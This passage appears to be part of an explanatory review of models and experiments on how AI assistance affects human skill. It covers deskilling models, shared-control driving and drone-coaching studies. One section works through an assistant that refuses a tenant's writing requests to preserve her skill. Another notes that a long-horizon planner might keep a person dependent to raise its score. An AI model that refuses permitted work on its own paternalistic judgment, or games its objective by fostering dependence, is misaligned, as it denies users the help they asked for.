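In an invented example, every worker is either a novice or an expert. An expert's skill supplies ten units of input and a novice's supplies none. The first two units of input are worth 1.1 each and any further units 0.9 each. Each unit of effort subtracts 1 from that value, so workers make an effort only until total input reaches two. Novices become experts at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and experts become novices again at a rate of 2.

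| Units of AI help | Share of experts | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 5.9 |
| 1 | 35% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 5% | 6.2 |

More help never lowers the output of a novice or an expert, but average output falls because there are fewer experts. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the whole population. Once novices make no effort at all, further help can't reduce their learning, so average output rises again. A good enough AI eventually makes up for the missing experts.

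The general condition looks at the amount of help at which workers on level $m$ just stop making an effort. If skill decays fast enough, more AI lowers long-run productivity over some range below that point when

$$-\frac{d}{dA}\log \prod_{j=1}^{m}\lambda(e_j) \;>\; \frac{d}{dA}\log\,(y_{m+1} - y_m)$$

where $e_j$ is the effort of workers on level $j$ and $y_m$ is the output of a worker on level $m$. The left side is the percentage by which a little more AI slows the climb to the next level. The right side is the percentage by which it widens the next level's lead in output. In the example, the two sides are 10 and 0.1.

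When skill barely decays, almost everyone eventually reaches the top skill level and productivity doesn't fall. The paper therefore predicts that the fall is more likely for advanced or newly learned skills, such as using a new programming library, than for basic ones. It also finds that productivity can fall even when workers are fully rational and take the effect on their future skill into account. Novices work harder in that case, but a worker can still sensibly decide that becoming an expert isn't worth the effort.

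### When the AI sometimes fails

The same paper describes another way that better AI can reduce productivity, unrelated to skill loss. In this case, the AI works with some probability and otherwise contributes nothing, and the worker has to choose her effort before she knows whether it will work.

Suppose a completed job produces an output of 1, and doing it all herself takes the worker effort equivalent to 0.2 of output. An AI that could do the whole job but works only 70% of the time is too risky to depend on, so she still does everything and output stays at 1. If the AI works 90% of the time, she stops making an effort, so the more reliable AI lowers average output to 0.9. The worker is still better off, because she saves 0.2 in effort and loses only 0.1 in output. An employer or a patient who needs the output may not see this as an improvement.

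Making an unreliable AI more capable can lower output, depending on how returns to extra input diminish. If they diminish at an accelerating rate, output falls at first because the worker cuts her effort by more than the AI adds on average. If the rate slows instead, a more capable AI always raises output. Output also doesn't fall if the worker can check the AI's work perfectly before deciding what to do herself.

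Real workers can sometimes tell when the AI has failed, and skilled workers can probably tell more reliably. When the model includes this ability, the paper finds that a population can split into experts and novices. Experts notice the AI's failures and do the work themselves, which keeps them in practice. Novices don't notice, so they trust the AI and stay novices. If everyone were equally good at checking, effort would fall steadily as skill rose, and most people would cluster around one skill level. When better checking makes skilled people work harder than unskilled ones, the distribution of skill can have two peaks, depending on how fast skill decays.

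### When a whole population adopts AI

Unlike the models so far, Frigerio and colleagues' model has a population in which one person's use of AI affects others. Each person works either alone or with AI. The payoff from working alone is $b_h k$, proportional to skill $k$. In the simplest version, the payoff from working with AI is $b_a - c x$, where $x$ is the share of people using it. The coefficient $c$ reflects lost originality, since work done with similar tools tends to look alike. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards a floor $\eta$ while they use AI. People tend to copy others with higher payoffs, and they occasionally switch at random.

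As more people adopt AI, average skill falls, working alone pays less, and AI becomes more attractive. Crowding pushes the other way. Frigerio and colleagues measure the balance by

$$\Gamma = b_h(1-\eta) - c$$

In a simplified version that uses only average skill, the population can have two stable states if $\Gamma$ is more than eight times the rate of random switching. Either few people use AI and skills are high, or most people use it and skills are low.

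The population can get locked into using AI. In an example with $b_h=1$, $\eta=0$ and $c=0.25$, the benefit of AI, $b_a$, slowly rises. Most people keep working alone until it reaches about 0.925, and then the population switches to AI. If the benefit later falls, they keep using AI until it drops to about 0.325, because by then few of them are good at working alone. A tax or price rise that would have prevented widespread adoption may therefore be far too small to reverse it.

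Making AI output more varied reduces the crowding cost, which helps the people who use AI but also weakens one of the reasons they might go back to working alone. If nobody switched at random, everyone in the example would keep using AI as long as the benefit $b_a$ was above the crowding cost $c$. Halving $c$ would therefore halve the benefit needed to keep everyone using AI.

The simplified version overstates the lock-in because people who still work alone are more skilled than average, so their earnings stay high even when most of the population has lost its skill. The size of this effect depends on how fast skills change compared with how often people switch between working alone and using AI. When people switch often, they all get a similar mix of practice and disuse, so their skills stay similar and lock-in is strong. When they rarely switch, lock-in weakens, but the population splits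 into skilled people who work alone and others who depend on AI. Two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can differ greatly in how divided they are.

Copying others can also leave an individual worse off. A long-time AI user who sees a skilled colleague earn more by working alone can immediately decide to work alone too, but can't acquire the colleague's skill as quickly.

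### How far to trust these models

None of these models has been fitted to long-run data, but Huang and Vishnoi explain how this could be done. People choose which tasks to do without AI, so that work is a biased sample of their ability. Researchers would therefore have to randomly assign people some tasks to do without AI. With enough of these tasks, they could estimate the boundary and check whether people who start close together but on opposite sides of it drift apart. Huang and Vishnoi have so far illustrated the method only on synthetic data.

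Experiments support part of the feedback loop, since people who get answers from AI often learn less. There is much less evidence that they then rely on AI more because their skill has fallen behind. Habit, deadlines or an employer's rules may decide how much people use AI, and if reliance stays fixed for such reasons, Huang and Vishnoi's equations lead to a single outcome. Huang and Vishnoi tried many variants, with several skills at once or different measures of error, and found two outcomes each time. This suggests that the result is mathematically robust, but the variants aren't evidence that the loop exists, because they all assume it.

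Finding a population divided into skilled people and dependent ones wouldn't show which model is right either. Huang and Vishnoi would attribute the division to differences in early skill and reliance, *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* to differences in the ability to check AI output, and Frigerio and colleagues to people rarely switching between ways of working. The remedy would depend on the cause. Early practice without AI would help in the first case, and training people to check AI output would help in the second. In the third, encouraging people to switch more often would reduce the division but strengthen the lock-in.

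### What a planner would add

In all three models, the AI is a passive tool that does whatever tasks people give it, and the quality of its work doesn't depend on how its help affects them. In an assistance game, the assistant would choose its actions, and $k$ and $p$ would be part of the state.

Suppose an assistant with a skill of 0.5 can decline requests. The tenant has a skill of 0.4 and wants to hand over 30% of her writing, which would normally lead her to low skill. Assume that refusals don't change how she compares herself with the AI. If the assistant declines everything for about 0.74 time units, her skill reaches 0.5, while the share she wants to hand over rises to only 32%, just under the one third at the saddle. The assistant can then grant every request and she still ends up highly skilled, because the brief refusal has moved her across the boundary between the two outcomes.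 In the example of the monthly letters, by contrast, she kept her skill only as long as the assistant held back.

If the assistant's skill is 0.8, few people would put up with the refusals, because the refusals would have to last about 25 time units, and at one point she would want to hand over around 65% of her work.

Suppose the planner's only objective is to minimise errors in the finished work, and it compares doing everything itself with leaving everything to her. If she practises, her total error never exceeds $\ln(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92, because her errors shrink towards zero. The assistant's errors add up at $(1-a)^2$ per time unit forever. Practice gives the lower total after about 1.6 time units if the assistant's skill is 0.5, after 22 if it is 0.8, and after 365 if it is 0.95. A patient planner would therefore protect her skill even if it expected always to be available and its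 objective gave no value to skill itself. This result again depends on her eventually becoming better than the assistant.

A real assistant would also have to estimate $k$ from work that is partly its own. It could choose among kinds of help, such as an explanation that raises $\nu$ instead of a finished letter. The tenant could also take a declined request to another chatbot, in which case the refusal wouldn't give her any practice.

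## Can a helper assist now and still let the person learn?

When an assistant declines to write the tenant's letter, the tenant gets practice but no help. A learner driver who gets no help may crash. Researchers who work on vehicles and robots have therefore looked for learning-compatible assistance, which helps the person perform well now while their unaided performance improves.

Most of them start from shared control, which the robot-arm experiments also used. The machine carries out a weighted average of the software's command and the person's command, $u^H$. The assistance level $\lambda$ is the weight on the software's command.

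### How shared control hides mistakes

Suppose a bend needs the steering wheel at 30 degrees, and a learner turns it only 10. If the software commands the correct 30 and its input has weight $\lambda = 0.8$, the car steers as if she had turned the wheel $0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 10 = 26$ degrees. She runs slightly wide and may conclude that 10 degrees is nearly enough, but if she turns the wheel that far on the same bend without the software, she leaves the road.

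*Proximal State Nudging* identifies this as a reason why useful help can fail to teach, since learners may credit a good result to their own incorrect input. Blending also weakens the feedback that would correct them. If the cost of bad steering is the square of the error, and the software's command $u^*$ is correct, the cost with help is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,(u^H - u^*)^2$$

At $\lambda = 0.8$, the penalty for a mistake is 4% of what it would be without help. Halving her error from 20 degrees to 10 would reduce her penalty by 300 points without help but by only 12 with it, and a bumpy road could easily hide a 12-point difference. Even at $\lambda = 0.5$, the level Tian and colleagues used, the penalty is a quarter of the unassisted one.

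A learner who knew $\lambda$ and the software's command could subtract the software's contribution and work out the effect of her own steering. But drivers have little time for this, and in many systems they can't see the command.

### Letting cheap mistakes through

Bragg and Brunskill (2019), in *Fake It till You Make It*, argued that assistants should often support learning or skill maintenance as well as performance. They called this "learning-compatible performance support". Their algorithm, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, either leaves the person's action alone or replaces it with an expert's, rather than averaging the two.

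The algorithm compares the long-run value of the expert's action in the current state with the value of hers:

$$\Delta Q(s) = Q^*(s, a^R) - Q^*(s, a^H)$$

If this gap is below a threshold, her action stands. Above the threshold, the algorithm overrides her with a probability proportional to the gap. Suppose the threshold is 2 points and the probability is 10% per point. A mistake that loses 1 point always stands, one that loses 4 points stands 60% of the time, and one that loses 10 points never stands.

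When the assistant lets a mistake through, the learner sees its full effect. The random overrides matter for moderately serious mistakes. If the assistant always blocked the 4-point mistake, she could make it a hundred times without ever seeing its effect.

Bragg and Brunskill report that the algorithm greatly improved learning while providing a high level of support in several tasks, including a complex flight-control problem. But their learners were simulated, as *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues, 2022) points out.

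According to *Proximal State Nudging*, the algorithm also assumes that the learner updates by Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the state it reached. It can learn from an action it didn't choose, as long as its record shows which action the machine carried out, and this is close to $m = 1$ in the skill formula. But a person whose hands were moving the other way might not notice the override, or might learn little from it.

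The assistant also needs good estimates of $Q^*$ to judge how serious a mistake is. An engineer can get these for a simple simulated task by training an expert program. *Proximal State Nudging* reports that such experts were hard to train for realistic driving, so it compares its method with Stochastic Q-Bumpers only on simulated learners.

### Choosing which part to practise

Another way to help is to find out which part of a task the person can't do and have her practise that. Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues automated this in 2022 for tasks that depend on movement:

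1. A program called CompILE cuts expert demonstrations into segments and groups the segments with similar actions. Each group counts as a skill, such as a type of pen stroke.
2. The learner attempts several tasks that between them need many of the skills. The algorithm looks for skills that the expert used and the learner didn't, and gives more weight to those missing early in the task.
3. It builds drills from the sequences in which the missing skills most often occur.

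The researchers tested this on people who parked a simulated car with an unintuitive joystick or wrote Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad. In both tasks, people who practised individual skills improved significantly more than people who did a similar amount of practice on whole demonstrations. The average advantage was around 40%. Practising segments of equal duration instead of individual skills worked significantly worse for parking but not for writing.

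The evidence for personalised drills is weaker. They produced up to 25% more improvement than practising skills separately, but the difference did not reach the usual level of significance for either writing ($p \approx 0.06$) or parking ($p \approx 0.09$). Drills that weren't matched to the learner had no significant advantage.

People who got personalised parking drills tried to reverse into the space, as the expert would have, in 53% of cases, compared with 27% for the others. Yet people who had practised separate skills rated their practice as more helpful. So learners' ratings may again be a poor guide to what they have learned.

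These learners had no help while they were performing the task, so the experiments are about teaching and not about assistance. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, combined the two in a system called Z-COACH. It is based on the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The system compares a driver's laps with and without shared control, and gives each skill $z$ a score:

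$$\mathrm{zpd}(z) = \sum_i p_{z,i}\,\big[\text{score}_i(\text{with help}) - \text{score}_i(\text{without help})\big]$$

Here $i$ runs over segments of the track, and $p_{z,i}$ is the probability that segment $i$ involves skill $z$. Z-COACH then chooses steering, braking or throttle for the driver to practise. She gets full control of the chosen input ($\lambda = 0$), while the software keeps 80% of the control over the other two. This greatly reduces the problem of credit, because if she is practising throttle, for example, every movement of the throttle is her own.

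To check the scores, the researchers hired a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 drivers and rank the three skills in the order he would teach them. For the ten drivers whose assisted laps had used $\lambda = 0.8$, Z-COACH agreed with him more than 90% of the time. Agreement was significantly lower when the formula ignored the assisted laps. Ten drivers is a small sample, and the coach put braking first for only two of the 20, so the choice was mostly between steering and throttle.

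Another 30 drivers practised for five minutes, either alone or with Z-COACH. The table shows how their unaided driving changed from the start of the session to the end.

| Average change in unaided driving | Practised alone | Practised with Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 seconds | −29 seconds |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Jerkiness (lower is smoother) | +2.1 | −6.6 |
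| Share of laps finished within three minutes | +7 points | +28 points |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. They are good evidence that practising with help can make people better at driving alone than the same amount of practice without help. They are weaker evidence that the score picks the right skill, because nobody practised a randomly chosen skill with the same kind of help. The screen also showed drivers which skill to work on, and they might benefit from concentrating on any single control.

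Wang and colleagues, who built the drone-racing coach, criticise Z-COACH for keeping the assistance level fixed. A helper that varied the level would have to decide when the person can learn from having more control.

### How Proximal State Nudging works

*Proximal State Nudging* makes this decision for individual states, such as a particular position and speed on the track. The method has three parts.

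First, it estimates how learnable each state is, by comparing the reward a learner can expect from that point on with and without help:

$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{without help}]$$

It rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If the learner would do equally well with or without help, $\phi$ is low because, according to the paper, such a state is either too easy to teach her anything or so hard that she fails even with help.

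Second, it plans a short way ahead. It samples several possible paths, or trajectories, from the learner's current state and scores each trajectory $\tau$ by

$$J(\tau) = w_1 \times (\text{average } \phi \text{ along } \tau) + w_2 \times R(\tau)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the task reward. It takes the first action of the highest-scoring trajectory. Both weights were 0.5 in all the experiments.

Third, it reduces the assistance level where $\phi$ is high:

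$$\lambda' = \lambda\,(1 - \phi(s))$$

Suppose a driver approaching a bend could stay on the ideal line, where $\phi$ is 0.2 and the task reward is 0.9, or go slightly wide, where $\phi$ is 0.7 and the reward is 0.6. The ideal line scores 0.55 and the wide one 0.65, so the planner nudges her wide. If $\lambda$ is normally 0.8, it falls to 0.24 on the wide line, compared with 0.64 on the ideal one. She is in a harder position there and provides about three-quarters of the steering. Under the squared-error measure used earlier, her mistakes receive 58% of the full penalty, compared with 13% on the ideal line. The method gives up some performance now so that she gets feedback she can learn from.

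The method needs an expert policy and recordings of learners with and without help, but it doesn't need $Q^*$ or a rule for how the person learns. The paper suggests it could also work for coding assistants, which could vary their help between a token, a line and a whole function.

### Simulated landings

The first test used LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft by firing its left, right or main engine, or none. These commands can't be averaged, so the software shares control by picking the expert's command with probability $\lambda$ and the student's otherwise. Each student was a neural network that learned from 300 attempts with $\lambda = 0.1$. The researchers re-estimated $\phi$ every 30 attempts.

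After 90 attempts, $\phi$ was low directly below the starting point, where landing was easy, and at the far right, where it was very hard. The method therefore nudged students towards positions somewhat off centre. When these students later flew alone, their rate of successful landings was significantly higher than that of students who had trained alone or with any of the three other forms of help, which included Stochastic Q-Bumpers and ordinary blending. During training, they crashed less than students without help and earned about as much reward while assisted as students using Stochastic Q-Bumpers.

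The simulation doesn't test whether the method solves the problem of credit, because the published algorithm stores the action that the spacecraft carried out in the student's memory, so a simulated student never mistakes the expert's action for its own. The result supports the idea that learners, at least of this kind, learn more from some states than from others. Testing whether people can learn while software mixes its commands with theirs would require a study with human participants.

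### Racing and parking

The researchers ran two studies in a driving simulator, each with 30 people, mostly university students. Ten people in each study practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with blended control at $\lambda = 0.8$, and ten alone.

In the racing study, everyone drove two laps alone, practised for two laps, then drove two more alone. In the parking study, people parked alone twice, practised four times, then parked alone twice from a familiar starting angle and twice from an unfamiliar one. The table compares the results for Proximal State Nudging with those for the other two groups.

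| Measure | Compared with blended control | Compared with practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in unaided lap time | About five times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: improvement in smoothness and closeness to an expert's line | Larger, but not significantly | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similarly low | Less than half as many |
| Parking: improvement in unaided time and collisions | Larger, with strong evidence mainly for the unfamiliar angle, where the gain was over seven times as large | Larger, with strong evidence mainly for the unfamiliar angle |
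| Parking: collisions during practice | Significantly more | Less than 60% as many |

The method was clearly better than ordinary blended control at teaching people to drive, though people learning to park with it had more collisions during practice. The comparison with practising alone is closer. People who practised alone improved their lap times most, which the paper suggests may be because they focused on speed and neglected smooth driving. Crashes do no harm in a simulator, so someone who only wanted a faster lap there would have done better without the method. On a real track, the extra crashes from practising alone could easily outweigh the faster lap.

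This result seems to conflict with the Z-COACH study, in which drivers on the same simulated track improved their lap times less when they practised alone than when they had help. But the two studies used different kinds of help and different amounts of practice. Z-COACH also gave drivers full control of one part of the task and told them which part it was. Both studies had small groups, so the difference either one found between practice methods could change a lot if the study were repeated.

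The sevenfold gain is relative to blended control, and a ratio of two improvements can be very large when the smaller one is close to zero. It doesn't mean that people became seven times better at parking, or learned seven times as much as they would have alone.

The method may also have worked best from the unfamiliar angle for a simpler reason, which is that drivers learned to go directly in front of the space before parking, a routine that works from many starting angles. In the parking study, the task reward in the planning score was a fixed constant, so the planner chose among eight positions purely by $\phi$ and guided the driver to the chosen position before she began to park. The highest-rated position was directly in front of the space. Some participants' comments fit this explanation, since people trained with the method more often mentioned new strategies, such as where to turn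 the wheel, while people who had practised alone mainly mentioned how sensitive the wheel was.

If that is what they learned, an instructor could have taught it by pointing to a good spot on the road. To test whether $\phi$ contributed anything, researchers would need a comparison group that the software guided to a sensible position chosen without $\phi$, and neither driving study had one.

The paper is subtitled *Reducing Skill Atrophy from AI Assistance*, but its participants were learning unfamiliar simulator tasks, so the studies measured how well people acquired a skill, not whether they kept it. The tests were in the same session as the practice, which lasted about an hour. Some of the improvement may have been a short-lived adjustment to the simulator, and the researchers call for longer studies of retention.

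### Does a need for help show what someone can learn?

Z-COACH and Proximal State Nudging both assume that people can learn most where help makes the biggest difference. This is plausible when the help is a hint. A child who solves a problem after a hint has worked out the rest herself, so her success shows that she was close to solving it alone. But in shared control, the software does part of the driving, so a large improvement with help may show only that the software drives well.

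The squared-error example makes the problem clear. The difference that help makes to the cost of a mistake is

$$\big[1 - (1-\lambda)^2\big]\,(u^H - u^*)^2$$

At $\lambda = 0.8$, this is 96% of the loss the mistake would cause without help. The measure therefore ranks situations almost entirely by how badly she does alone, and for a complete beginner it is highest on the bend she is furthest from mastering.

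Longer tasks introduce an upper limit. If the spacecraft is so far off course that it crashes with or without help, help makes little difference, which is why the far right of LunarLander got a low score. But this limit depends on which states the software can recover from. With better software or a higher $\lambda$, more states would count as learnable even if the learner hadn't changed.

Some situations will always need help. Suppose a gust of wind requires a correction within a twentieth of a second, which software can make but no human pilot can. The difference between the software and a pilot stays large however long she practises, so the method would keep nudging her towards gusts and giving her less help with them.

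The measure's agreement with the racing coach is evidence for it, but his rankings reflect his judgement about what to teach first, not what drivers later learned. A more direct test would randomly assign people to practise in states with high or low $\phi$, then compare how much their unaided performance improved in each. This would need many people, since each can practise only a few states in an hour, but it would test the assumption separately from the rest of these systems.

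The measure also has a problem with skills a person already has. Help makes little difference to an expert, so $\phi$ is low and $\lambda'$ stays close to $\lambda$. The method therefore helps her most with what she already does well, which could cause the atrophy it is meant to prevent.

The earlier skill formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose she learns nothing from the help itself ($m = 0$), her performance with help is always 0.95 (so $\phi = 0.95 - k$), $\lambda'$ is the share of practice she misses, and $\lambda = 0.8$. An expert with a skill of 0.9 then gets an assistance level of 0.76. If the rates of learning and loss are equal, her skill falls and settles at about 0.53. If she loses skill at a tenth of the rate at which she learns it, it settles at 0.82.

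Constant help at 0.8 would leave her at 0.20 and 0.71 in those two cases, so reducing help where $\phi$ is high is clearly better than keeping it constant. But someone who started as an expert still loses skill. To keep an airline pilot in practice, the assistant would also have to help less with tasks she does well, perhaps depending on how long ago she last did them alone.

The planning score rewards the assistant for keeping the person in states where $\phi$ is high, whether or not she learns from them. Suppose practice lowers $\phi$ from 0.7 to 0.1 and raises the task reward with help from 0.85 to 0.95. With both weights at 0.5, the drop in $\phi$ lowers the score by 0.30 and the higher task reward raises it by only 0.05, so the assistant's score is lower after she has learned.

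This did no harm in the experiments, because the planner planned only a short way ahead and treated $\phi$ as fixed while doing so. But a planner that planned months ahead and predicted how the person would learn might score highest by keeping her at a level where she still needed help. Rewarding the assistant for increases in her skill, as Wang and colleagues do with their drone-racing coach, removes this incentive.

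## What happens when the assistant is rewarded for how well the person does alone?

Wang and colleagues built a drone-racing coach that is rewarded only for how well the learner would fly without it, not for fast laps flown with its help.

### The Coaching Game

Wang and colleagues call their model the Human–AI Coaching Game. It differs from an assistance game in two ways. What the coach can't see is the learner's skill $k$, which takes one of a finite number of levels from 0 to 1, rather than what she wants. The two players also have different rewards. The learner earns the task reward for what the drone actually does, help included. The coach earns the "value of independence":

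$$r^C(s_t, k_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j\, r^{\text{task}}(s_{t+j}, a^H_{t+j}) \;\middle|\; \lambda = 0 \text{ from time } t \text{ on}\right]$$

The value of independence is the total task reward the learner could expect if the help stopped for good now, given her current situation and skill, with later rewards counting for less. Her skill can keep changing after the help stops, so the total reflects what she would go on to learn by herself.

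The formula depends on the state $s_t$ as well as on skill, so a coach could raise its score by leaving the drone lined up with the next gate, because even a beginner does better from there. In their theoretical analysis, Wang and colleagues remove this loophole by averaging over the fixed set of positions from which people start their unassisted laps. The average, $V(k)$, depends only on skill.

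### Training on simulated learners

A coach that learns by trial and error needs far more pupils than any study could recruit, so Wang and colleagues simulated them. The training works as follows:

1. An expert program learns to fly the course and then stays fixed. Wang and colleagues penalised it for high speed and steep tilts, because an expert trained only to get through the gates flew in ways that beginners could not follow.
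2. A simulated learner picks a command at random from a range centred on the best one. The range narrows as her skill rises.
3. The coach, which sees her true skill during training, sets the assistance level $\lambda$ separately for roll and yaw, and the drone executes the mixture.
4. After each success or failure, such as passing a gate or crashing, her skill may move up or down.
5. The coach receives the change in her skill, $k_t - k_{t-1}$, as its reward.

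The fourth step follows a probabilistic automaton, which is a set of levels with a probability for each move between them. After a success, the learner moves up with probability $\alpha_S$, moves down with another probability, or stays where she is. After a failure, she moves up with probability $\alpha_F$ or stays. Wang and colleagues chose the general shape of these probabilities so that successes help beginners most, skilled people learn more from failures, and skill becomes harder to lose as it grows. They varied the exact curves between simulated learners so that the coach would not depend on any one curve.

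Much of the coach's behaviour follows from these curves. Leave aside the loss of skill, and let $w$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of moving up is then

$$w\,\alpha_S + (1-w)\,\alpha_F$$

As an invented example, suppose a beginner has $\alpha_S = 0.3$ and $\alpha_F = 0.1$, and succeeds 20% of the time alone and 90% with full help. Her chance of improving is 14% alone and 28% with help. A more experienced pilot has $\alpha_S = 0.05$ and $\alpha_F = 0.3$, and succeeds 70% of the time alone and 95% with help. Her chance of improving is 12.5% alone and about 6% with help. So the coach should fly for the beginner and let the experienced pilot fly alone. Because the chance of improving is linear in $w$, the best coach aims for as many successes as possible when $\alpha_S$ is larger than $\alpha_F$, and as few as possible when $\alpha_F$ is larger.

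The trained coach gave beginners more help than better pilots, and it changed the assistance level most sharply near the gates, where an attempt succeeds or fails. Both patterns roughly follow from the assumed curves, so although they look sensible, they are not independent evidence about good teaching.

In the model, a success also counts the same whoever produced it. A beginner is as likely to improve when the coach steers her through a gate at full assistance as when she steers through it herself. This corresponds to $m = 1$ in the earlier skill formula, which probably overstates how much a person learns when the machine does the work.

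### From skill back to independence

The coach trains on the change in the person's skill as a substitute for the value of independence, which would require simulating a long solo flight from every moment of every lap. These changes add up to the final skill minus the starting skill, so the coach can't gain by letting a skill slip and then rebuilding it.

Wang and colleagues prove that if $V(k)$ never falls as skill rises, and coach A gives the learner at least as good a chance of moving up from every level as coach B does, then A's total discounted value of independence is at least as high as B's. In the proof, two learners start at the same level, one with each coach. At every later time, A's learner is at least as likely as B's to have reached any given level, and a higher level is worth at least as much as a lower one when the learner flies alone.

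The proof assumes that skill never falls, though the automaton used in training allows it to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument becomes "more delicate" without this assumption and needs further conditions. Suppose there are two skill levels. With coach A, a learner at the low level has a 30% chance of moving up each round, and a learner at the high level has a 30% chance of dropping back. With coach B, the chances are 20% and 5%. Coach A's learner is more likely to move up, but in the long run she spends only half her time at the high level, compared with 80% for coach B's. The proposition therefore doesn't cover falling skill, which is the case that matters most for deskilling. The training reward does penalize the coach for lost skill, so the gap in the proof isn't necessarily a flaw in the coach.

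The coach's planning horizon is also short for an objective about long-term independence. It acts 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so an improvement five seconds away counts for about 8% of an immediate one, and an improvement ten seconds away for less than 1%. Each simulated episode ends as soon as the learner's skill changes, and a new learner with a random skill level replaces her. The coach therefore learns to produce the next small improvement quickly.

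If skill only rises, as in the proposition, this is also the best long-run plan, because a learner never has to get worse before getting better. But a human tennis coach may have a pupil change her grip and play badly for a month to improve in the long run, and a coach trained this way could not discover such a plan.

### Estimating skill from segment times

The coach can't observe a real person's $k$, so it keeps a separate belief about her skill at each gate and updates it from the time she takes to reach and pass that gate. A pilot study supplied a target time for each skill level, and the coach treats actual times as normally distributed around the target.

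Suppose a beginner typically needs six seconds for a segment and an expert needs two, both with a standard deviation of one second. If the coach starts with even odds and the learner takes three seconds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is an expert to 98%.

That would be a serious mistake if the coach had done most of the steering. The system avoids the problem by having the learner fly an unassisted lap after every three coached ones. This is a simple way to measure the skill that joint performance hides, and the lap is also useful practice. But time is an imperfect measure of skill, since a careful pilot may be slower than a reckless one.

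After a crash, the system puts the drone back one gate before the place where the learner failed, so that she can enter the segment with some momentum. It then has her try again with help.

### The drone-racing study

Wang and colleagues tested the coach in a flight simulator on 33 people, most of whom had never flown a drone. The course had 12 gates in a figure of eight. Everyone flew two laps alone, then 15 laps with one of three coaches (about 40 minutes), then two more laps alone. Software controlled thrust and pitch even when participants flew alone, so they only had to steer.

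The new coach was compared with two others, one that gradually reduced its help over the session and one that changed the pilot's commands as little as it could while still keeping her safe and on course. All three groups heard the same spoken tips and saw the expert's command displayed next to their own. The table shows the average change in unaided flying, with the p-value for each group's before-and-after comparison.

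| | New coach | Rule-based fading | Minimal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in lap time | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 6.2% (p = 0.62) |
| Reduction in failures per lap | 3.52 (p < 0.001) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

People with the new coach clearly flew better afterwards, but it is much less clear that they improved more than people with the other coaches. One group's change can be significant and another's not, even when the two changes don't differ significantly. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, all four differences favoured the new coach, but the p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.16.

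The abstract nevertheless reports "significant gains in human learning outcomes over state-of-the-art AI coaching baselines", which readers will take to mean that the direct comparisons with those baselines were statistically significant. The project page, the University of Pennsylvania's *AI Coaching*, lists p-values for the new coach's own gains but only effect sizes for the comparisons.

Wang and colleagues reasonably attribute the p-values to the size of the groups, which had 11 people each. A study would need roughly 30 to 45 people per group to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the true differences were as large as the ones they observed (0.60 to 0.76 standard deviations). The estimates are promising, but differences this large could also arise by chance in groups this small.

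They also write that fading reduced failures by about a third as much as the new coach did. That is roughly true of the standardised effect, which divides the average change by how much the change varied between people. In failures per lap, fading's reduction was 57% of the new coach's (2.00 compared with 3.52).

The fading coach may not have been tested fairly. Its method comes from *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), whose schedule for car racing starts with full assistance and forces it to zero only after trial 23. Wang and colleagues kept the original settings with minimal changes but ended the session after 15 laps, so some people may still have had a good deal of help at the end. The original method also responds to how well the learner is driving, although Wang and colleagues describe it as ignoring her skill. It sets the assistance level for the next trial based on the racing score in the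 current one, within upper and lower limits, but doesn't adjust for where she is on the track.

No group practised without a coach. Such a group would have been a valuable comparison, because in the racing study of *Proximal State Nudging*, the people who practised alone improved their lap times most. Wang and colleagues also don't make clear whether all three groups flew the unassisted laps during training. If only the new coach's group did, some of its advantage may come from extra solo flying.

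The final test came at the end of the same session and on the same course. Wang and colleagues report no later test, so nobody knows how much of the improvement lasted until the next day, or whether it would carry over to a different course. The paper also doesn't explain why the shares of participants with no, casual and regular experience (61.1%, 36.1% and 2.8%) fit 36 people (22, 13 and 1) but not 33. If three people dropped out, it would help to know which groups they were in.

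### Does a coach need a reward of its own?

Wang and colleagues call coaching "fundamentally" non-cooperative because the rewards differ. But researchers had shown long before that two players who share a reward can also find it worthwhile to teach.

In the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human gives up a little reward to teach the robot, which then acts alone. If the person will later act alone instead, the assistant has the same reason to teach them.

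The value of independence even appears by itself in a shared reward. Suppose the assistant leaves with probability $q$ after each round, and both players want to maximise the total task reward, including what the person earns after it has gone. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} [\gamma(1-q)]^t\,\big[\,r^{\text{task}}_t + \gamma q\, r^C_{t+1}\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is this round's result with help. The second is the value of independence at the start of the next round, weighted by the chance that the assistant has just left. With the tenant's numbers, this gives the earlier formula for always taking over. The Coaching Game keeps only the second term.

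The two objectives lead to nearly the same behaviour when the coaching is short and the learner flies alone for a long time afterwards. Suppose that stepping back lowers the score by 0.3 on each of 15 coached laps, or 4.5 in total, and raises the learner's score by 0.01 on each lap she later flies alone. Without discounting, a helper with the shared reward should step back if she will fly more than 450 laps alone. Wang and colleagues' coach would step back even if she never flew again.

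A shared reward can make teaching worthwhile even if the teacher never leaves, as long as the learner makes some decisions herself. *To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) imagines two robots that take turns collecting cans from beaches. The older robot, which nobody can reprogram, goes to whichever of two beaches has yielded more cans on average so far. The newer robot knows the true averages and can also reach a third beach with a higher average.

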